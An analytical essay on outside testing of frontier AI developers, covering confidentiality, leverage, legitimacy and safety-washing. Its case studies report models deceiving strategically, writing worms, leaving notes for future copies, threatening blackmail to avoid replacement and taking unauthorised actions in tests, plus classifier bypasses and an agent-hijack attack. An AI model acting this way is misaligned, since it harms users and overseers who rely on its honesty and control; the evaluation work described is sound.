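Suppose METR learns that Anthropic's agents have invented a training method that achieves the same results with a third of the computing power. Competitors would pay a great deal for the method, and its invention would also be the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR could publish how much computing power the method saves and how little human help the agents needed, without revealing how it works. Readers could judge the risk fairly well from that.

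Anthropic could reply that even the size of the saving is valuable information, because a competitor that knows a threefold saving is possible will look for it. That is plausible, but if METR has to remove the number too, readers have little more than METR's word that the agents did something important.

But the argument only justifies keeping the number from competitors. A second evaluator, a regulator or a board committee could read it in confidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusion. METR did something similar earlier in 2026, when it received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to OpenAI's board committee, and Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic. The public would still have to trust someone, but it could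 be more confident if two independent readers agreed, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

Publishing later is a weaker solution. One of OpenAI's sample contract terms ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain secret. Two years is too long to delay a warning about research that may be accelerating, and the trade-secret exception would still cover the training method.

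### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also get information from employees, who can get into trouble for sharing it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked them to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had brought in METR.

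OpenAI said an investigation had found that three people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publicly explain what the three had shared or how.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers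 for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

The researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. If so, evaluators inside the company will find it harder to learn about problems that aren't in the documents. OpenAI's rule that Apollo may talk freely only with approved employees limits what Apollo can hear, but those employees at least know that the company has allowed the conversation.

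## Leverage: when outside findings changed a decision

Leverage, the power to make a developer delay, change, stop or disclose something it otherwise would not have, generally requires four conditions:

1. The tester finds something the developer did not know, or knew and would not say.
2. The finding arrives before the developer decides.
3. People outside the company can hear about it.
4. The developer pays a price for ignoring it.

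A tester has leverage when ignoring its findings would hurt the developer, which could mean bad press, lost customers or trouble with a regulator. Without leverage, a tester can still help or persuade a developer, and it is easy to mistake either for leverage. Suppose a tester privately reports a way around a developer's safeguards, and nobody else will ever learn that the developer knew. If the developer was looking for such flaws and fixes this one, the tester has helped it. If the developer thought the flaw was trivial and the evidence changed its mind, the tester has persuaded it. The tester would need leverage if the developer understood the evidence and still preferred to do nothing.

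Help and persuasion can make a model much safer, and may well have done more good so far than leverage has. But they work only if the developer is willing to act, which is least likely when the right response is expensive, such as cancelling a launch.

Outsiders rarely know what a developer would have done without a tester's finding. The best clues are whether the developer already knew about the problem, whether it had asked someone to look for the problem, and whether it disputed the finding.

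### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the system card. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Apollo did not believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because the snapshot deceived people so often when deception was useful.

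Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. It said Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen. It blamed most of the problem on the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model at the start of a conversation. Given such a prompt, an early snapshot searched illegal marketplaces for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic's staff discovered that they had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the only cause, and they needed several training changes to fix the problem.

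Anthropic would probably have made those changes without Apollo. Its staff already knew about the behaviour, and a company that sells a model to businesses has good reasons not to ship one that will follow any instruction in a system prompt. Apollo's advice may have added some urgency.

Once Anthropic believed it had fixed the problem, Apollo could have checked by running the same tests on the final model. Anthropic launched without those results, inferring from its own tests that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios. But in another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, more often than earlier models had. Anthropic had designed that scenario to leave the model no other way to survive, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary use, but it does make a retest look more valuable.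 A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not brought Apollo back, but thought that companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse.

The public learned of Apollo's advice because Anthropic disclosed it at launch, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nothing suggests that Apollo forced the disclosure.

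### Flaws that government testers found

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what UK AISI and CAISI had found in its safeguards. The two institutes attacked successive versions of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations, before and after Anthropic deployed them. The simplest flaw that Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes is that a false note claiming a human had reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers entirely. Anthropic patched that flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

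CAISI's best-documented finding was in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access but red-teamed the system after its release in July 2025. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer during that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

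UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, meeting the company's staff about once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its classifiers. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. VentureBeat reported that 16 biosafety researchers from OpenAI's own Red Teaming Network made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and that OpenAI used such findings to make fixes before launch.

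The developers would probably not have found all of these flaws in time by themselves. CAISI needed specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI to see that the ChatGPT Agent flaws were dangerous. But once the developers knew about the flaws, they had a strong reason to act, because an attacker could have used them against customers. The developers had also made an effort to help the testers. Anthropic gave them live classifier scores, and OpenAI let UK AISI read its safety monitors' reasoning and switched off the system that would have banned UK AISI's accounts.

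In these cases, then, the developers wanted the help. UK AISI likewise describes part of its purpose as helping leading developers make their systems more secure. Testers may also have helped persuade Anthropic to restructure its classifiers, since it could have settled for a patch. Neither company described holding back a launch in any of these cases because a tester insisted.

### The decisions in OpenAI's account

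Two months later, in its general account of outside testing, OpenAI said it would explain how third-party assessments had "shaped deployment decisions". It reported that outside evaluations of GPT-5 supplemented its own, and that the experts who scored biological scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent contributed to the overall assessment for each launch. But it did not identify any release it had delayed, restricted or cancelled as a result.

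The most specific change concerns gpt-oss. Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method of testing how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, and their feedback led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning process. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR was one of the reviewers and published a summary of its input in October 2025. By then the weights had been public for more than two months.

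This review mattered because OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them. If a better attack had shown that the model could reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk, the company would have had a strong reason not to release it. The review improved the evidence behind the decision, but OpenAI still released the model.

OpenAI accepted some of the reviewers' recommendations and rejected others, so it probably would not have made all of the changes without the reviewers. They influenced OpenAI mainly through persuasion. They may also have had a little leverage, because OpenAI's self-imposed rule of publishing its reasons for each rejection made it more embarrassing to turn down a good suggestion.

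### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, METR's task was instead to criticise the company's written arguments that its models posed little risk. It published three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026.

METR started work on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 20 August, when both models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were already on sale. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the models in ways that would make their written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic initially answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

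That cast doubt on the report's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because such pressure can teach a model to do so. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card.

Anthropic probably would not have made this correction at the time without METR, because its own first answer had been wrong. The finding was new and arrived before the report came out. METR was also going to publish a review, so it could have publicly criticised Anthropic for leaving the claim as it was. This is the best evidence in these reviews that a tester had leverage over what a developer disclosed. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had invited the criticism and may simply have wanted to get the facts right.

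The review also led to many smaller changes. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR still thought Anthropic was overconfident that the models had not recognised its alignment tests, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR had few ways to check what Anthropic told it. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

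The next review, in March 2026, covered the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist before the launch, so a reviewer deciding in January might have been harder to satisfy.

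METR's May review was the most critical. It covered the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too. Anthropic relied on a small survey of its staff, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

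METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it published two reviews, one of the section as METR first received it and one that took account of the expected changes. It recommended that readers use the first. This approach gives a reviewer some leverage because a developer can't hide its mistakes by fixing them, and so has a reason to be more careful next time.

Anthropic probably would not have rewritten the section without METR's criticism. But Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for three months, and METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the model was safe enough in this respect, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw it. METR has not yet publicly told a company that the risk from one of the company's models was unacceptable, which would be a much harder test of METR's leverage.

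### Has an outside tester ever stopped a release?

There is no documented case of a leading developer cancelling a release, or delaying it for long, because an outside tester advised it to. The closest case involved a government order and came three days after a launch.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, banned foreigners from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

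Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 against its will. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow bypass and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. It later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

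The finding changed Anthropic's behaviour because the government, not Amazon, could compel the company to act. Amazon also may not have been acting as an independent tester. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, and that one source suggested the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

The episode also makes a poor case for this kind of power. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the model went offline because of a minor finding, after much more thorough testing had found no serious flaw. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more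 than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Later that month the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Neither is an evaluator, and no outside test is known to have prompted the request.

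Amodei announced the longest delay on 30 November 2026, when he said Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six weeks and limit its use by staff (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. METR, SecureBio and Accenture were all working inside Anthropic by then, so one of them may have influenced the decision. But Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own choice, and no evaluator has claimed credit.

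A tester may have stopped a launch that confidentiality agreements kept from becoming public. That seems unlikely to have happened often, because a company that delayed a model on an evaluator's advice could cite the delay as evidence of its caution, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised much smaller fixes.

### If the developer can withdraw access

Some sceptics think voluntary testers can't have leverage, because a developer can stop working with any tester that causes it trouble. Testers need access to do their work and keep their standing, so on this view they will avoid conclusions that a developer would punish, and the developer will hear only criticism it is willing to accept.

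UK AISI's experience in 2026 gives this argument some support. In August it published an account of tests in which AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them in runs with Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. Only weeks after the account was published, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). By late September Anthropic had declined to submit a second model, and OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold one too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

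UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, and the tests had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, which was a sensible response. The timing doesn't prove that the pause was meant to punish the institute, and retaliation by Anthropic wouldn't explain OpenAI's decision. Whatever the reason, UK AISI could not require access to the models.

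The institute lost access to the next model, but the finding it had already published about the previous one still had consequences. Anthropic ran its own simulations, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

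One reply to the sceptics is that a developer that drops a tester can't take back a public report, and anyone can test the product once it is on sale. METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public and received deeper access afterwards. This reply is weaker when the developer has to approve the report, and it doesn't help with models used only inside the company.

Competition between developers can also protect testers. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could survive losing either one, and the company that kept working with it could advertise that. Amodei hopes for something like this, and said Anthropic's approach to the November delay was an attempt to use "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. But competition protects testers only if rivals behave differently. If both companies were withholding models from UK AISI at the same time, competition did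 little to help it.

Regulators offer much stronger protection, because they can act on a finding even after the developer has stopped listening to the tester. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly they can act, and the European Commission can now require access to a model or order a company to restrict it. But a confidentiality agreement may prevent a tester from sharing what it knows, and officials may act on a weak finding or ignore a strong one.

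Finally, a tester can refuse to vouch for a model. Apollo did so with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic launched it anyway, because it didn't need Apollo's approval. Anthropic lost a favourable line in the system card, which mattered little because it had other testers to name. A refusal would matter much more if a law or a big customer required an independent evaluator to confirm that a known problem had been fixed. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 based only on its own belief that the deception was fixed. It would have had to bring back Apollo or find another tester willing to check.

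## Legitimacy: what a tester's name gives a developer

A developer that names METR or UK AISI in a system card may gain legitimacy, meaning public acceptance of its conduct. It has earned that acceptance if the test could have gone badly and readers would have heard about it. If the tester's name reassures people regardless of what the test involved, the developer is relying on the tester's reputation.

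If a tester spotted serious flaws half the time, and the developer let it publish those findings half the time, three out of four seriously flawed models would reach the public without a warning from the tester. A clean report from that tester should reassure readers only slightly, even if the tester is well known.

Anthropic has probably gained some legitimacy of both kinds from METR. In November METR publicly disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold, which makes METR's agreement that the risk from automated research was low more credible. Anthropic gained less from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which they called "relatively lightweight", because it could have vetoed the result, and a company with a veto can let through only favourable reviews.

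### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using safety work to look more responsible than the work justifies. Applied to outside testing, the argument has three premises:

1. Readers take a named tester as a sign of approval.
2. The test was too narrow to support approval.
3. The developer knows this and uses the name anyway.

Gyges nearly made this charge in September 2026, writing that Amodei's proposal to have METR check Anthropic from inside was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight. More mildly, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

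Developers rarely claim a tester's approval outright. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that testers' participation was not an endorsement, and when Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". Such qualifications tend to disappear in the news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced METR only as "an independent monitoring group". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers in the headline that the company would not be able to silence its new evaluators. Boero was right that Anthropic had no veto, but three weeks later the company redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed, which readers of that headline would probably not have expected.

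Testers' names also don't seem to reassure people much. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people trusted the AI industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it. By then the leading developers had been naming outside testers for more than three years. The public might have trusted developers even less without the testers, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it suggests that a tester's name is worth less to a developer than the charge assumes.

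The tests are often too narrow. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and few looked at how a company manages risk. An auditor may also examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier model that only staff use, an error they call "portfolio blindness".

A narrow test can still support a limited claim. METR's week with GPT-4.5 was long enough for the modest estimate that OpenAI reported. Anthropic took more of a risk when it wrote that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own judgement, because METR had relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. The wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed the judgement.

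Developers know about these limits, because they have published many of them. OpenAI listed what ARC Evals had been unable to do with GPT-4, and Anthropic printed Apollo's reasons for not assessing Claude Opus 4.6. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December 2026 after it asked about the redactions in METR's assessment. White described METR as independent and said Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but refused to give the committee the unredacted report.

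Anthropic told Parliament that an independent body had checked its research speed, and that nobody else could easily check that body's work. This is frustrating for the committee, but it isn't deceptive. The charge of deception fits better when a developer discloses less, as xAI did when it reported outside tests of Grok 4 without naming the testers. An unnamed tester can't correct a developer's exaggeration, though the developer also gains little legitimacy from a tester it doesn't name.

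A milder criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic still holds. They disclose the limits of the testing where specialists will look, and they benefit when people repeat the tester's name without mentioning those limits.

### The replies

Testers can answer that they publish the limits of their tests themselves, as ARC Evals and Apollo have done. Publishing them protects careful readers, who may be a small minority.

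Another reply is that people learn to run strong tests by running weak ones. Paul Christiano defended the GPT-4 test this way in 2023, and METR's much deeper access to Anthropic today suggests he was largely right. Brundage and colleagues add that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what later, more formal oversight can realistically require. This could also hurt the testers, because lawmakers may copy a weak practice and make it permanent.

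Defenders also say that voluntary outside testing is better than none. This is clearly true if those are the only options, since government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed. It is less clear if voluntary testing gives politicians an excuse not to require anything stronger. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official said of the companies. But there is little sign that this White House would have made tests compulsory if METR had not tested models, and Illinois passed its audit law despite the voluntary testing.

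Researchers could study what readers infer from a tester's name by showing people the same safety summary with no tester, with METR's name and a two-day test, or with METR's name and a three-month test. If METR's name raised trust equally for both tests, developers would be gaining legitimacy from the name regardless of how long the test lasted.

A developer could check whether a test could have produced an unfavorable result by giving testers several models, some of which it had trained to misbehave, without saying which. The share of bad models the testers caught and were allowed to report would show how much to trust a clean result. Evidence about the developer's motives would have to come from inside the company, such as emails about why it invited a tester or a list of the reports it had blocked.

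### What financial auditing can teach

Financial auditors do something close to what evaluators hope to do. They read a company's confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors rely on without seeing the records themselves. Brundage and colleagues take this as proof that outsiders can review very sensitive information professionally, but they also draw warnings from auditing.

A company usually pays its own auditor, so an auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client to a more accommodating firm. This risk is greater when a few large clients provide most of the auditor's income. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can follow. Reforms since Enron have not removed these conflicts of interest.

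METR takes no fee from developers, but this solves only part of the client-pays problem, because METR needs access about as much as an accounting firm needs fees. It also depends on very few developers, since it has made all its joint evaluation reports with OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American financial auditors.

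Many people believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. The profession calls this difference the "expectations gap". It persists even though auditing has standard reports and long experience, which makes it the best support for the premise that readers take the naming of a tester as a sign of approval.

The comparison with financial auditing fails in several places. An accountant checks the books against detailed rules, but evaluators have no agreed rule for how dangerous a model may be. A developer can also change a model's tools or filters the day after a test, whereas last year's accounts stay the same after the audit. Finally, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with financial records.

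The biggest difference between auditors and testers is that the law generally requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, so an auditor who won't sign causes serious trouble. Testers have taken on the auditor's role of reassuring outsiders, but without a similar legal requirement. Apollo wouldn't sign off on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

### Levels of assurance

Accountants reduce the expectations gap a little by saying whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, regardless of whether it is good or bad for the company.

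| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can hope to catch | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Some honest mistakes | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal documents, interviews across the company | More mistakes, including in how the company manages risk | Early to mid-2026 |
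| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything of concern | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet possible |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed came closer to AAL-2 because of its length and its interviews with staff, though METR never tried the unreleased models.

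Auditors at AAL-1 or AAL-2 are unlikely to detect deliberate deception by the company. Readers who knew this would be much less reassured by the words "independently assessed" in a launch announcement. Printing the level beside the tester's name would therefore make it harder for a developer to gain legitimacy from the name alone. But companies might also advertise AAL-1 as a mark of approval without explaining that it is the lowest level.

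The levels don't solve the problem of dependence. Each higher level requires more access, and so more goodwill from the developer unless the law requires that access. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce also helped write the paper, and their organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted its recommendations. That is a reason to look for bias in the proposal, though few people without such ties know the work well enough to have written it.

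### The dispute over who the evaluators are

Testers gain legitimacy from developers too. Amodei named METR in his September essay as an example of the evaluators every frontier company should let in, which was valuable publicity for a nonprofit. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR belongs, published a letter setting conditions for such work, including access to the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the general idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The Commons committee's questions to Anthropic show that METR's findings now get politicians' attention.

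This standing also brought attacks, many of them concerning effective altruism, a movement founded by British academics that encourages people to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of its followers went into AI safety, some at the leading AI companies. In mid-September the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described the campaign as an attempt by opponents of regulation to discredit public anxiety about AI. Olson reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would use rules to protect their position.

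Some critics attacked METR directly. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared evaluators to the online disinformation researchers whom the group accuses of censorship. It also raised two objections that don't bear on the quality of METR's tests: METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

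The charge that testers are too close to the companies is more serious. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR said it took no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field had always been small and that people from the labs were well suited to evaluating models.

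These replies deal with money and timing, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the problem is structural. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the conflict in full. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a friendly charity funded the inspectors.

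Most people would trust those inspectors less, so the comparison has some force. But it holds only if the funders want lenient findings. Donors who fear that AI could destroy humanity may prefer alarming ones, which is what the political critics suspect. METR could in principle have both biases, exaggerating the danger of AI in general while being too lenient with Anthropic. Its published work doesn't clearly show either. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that particular risks were low while criticising the company's evidence.

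The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would put competitors in charge. Some people with Washington connections told Axios they were thinking of starting evaluation firms, but their political ties would also raise questions about conflicts of interest.

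The Forum's letter also asked each company to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities. If a nonprofit funded by worried donors, a commercial firm and a government institute all saw the same evidence and agreed, a critic would have to explain why their different biases had led them to the same conclusion.
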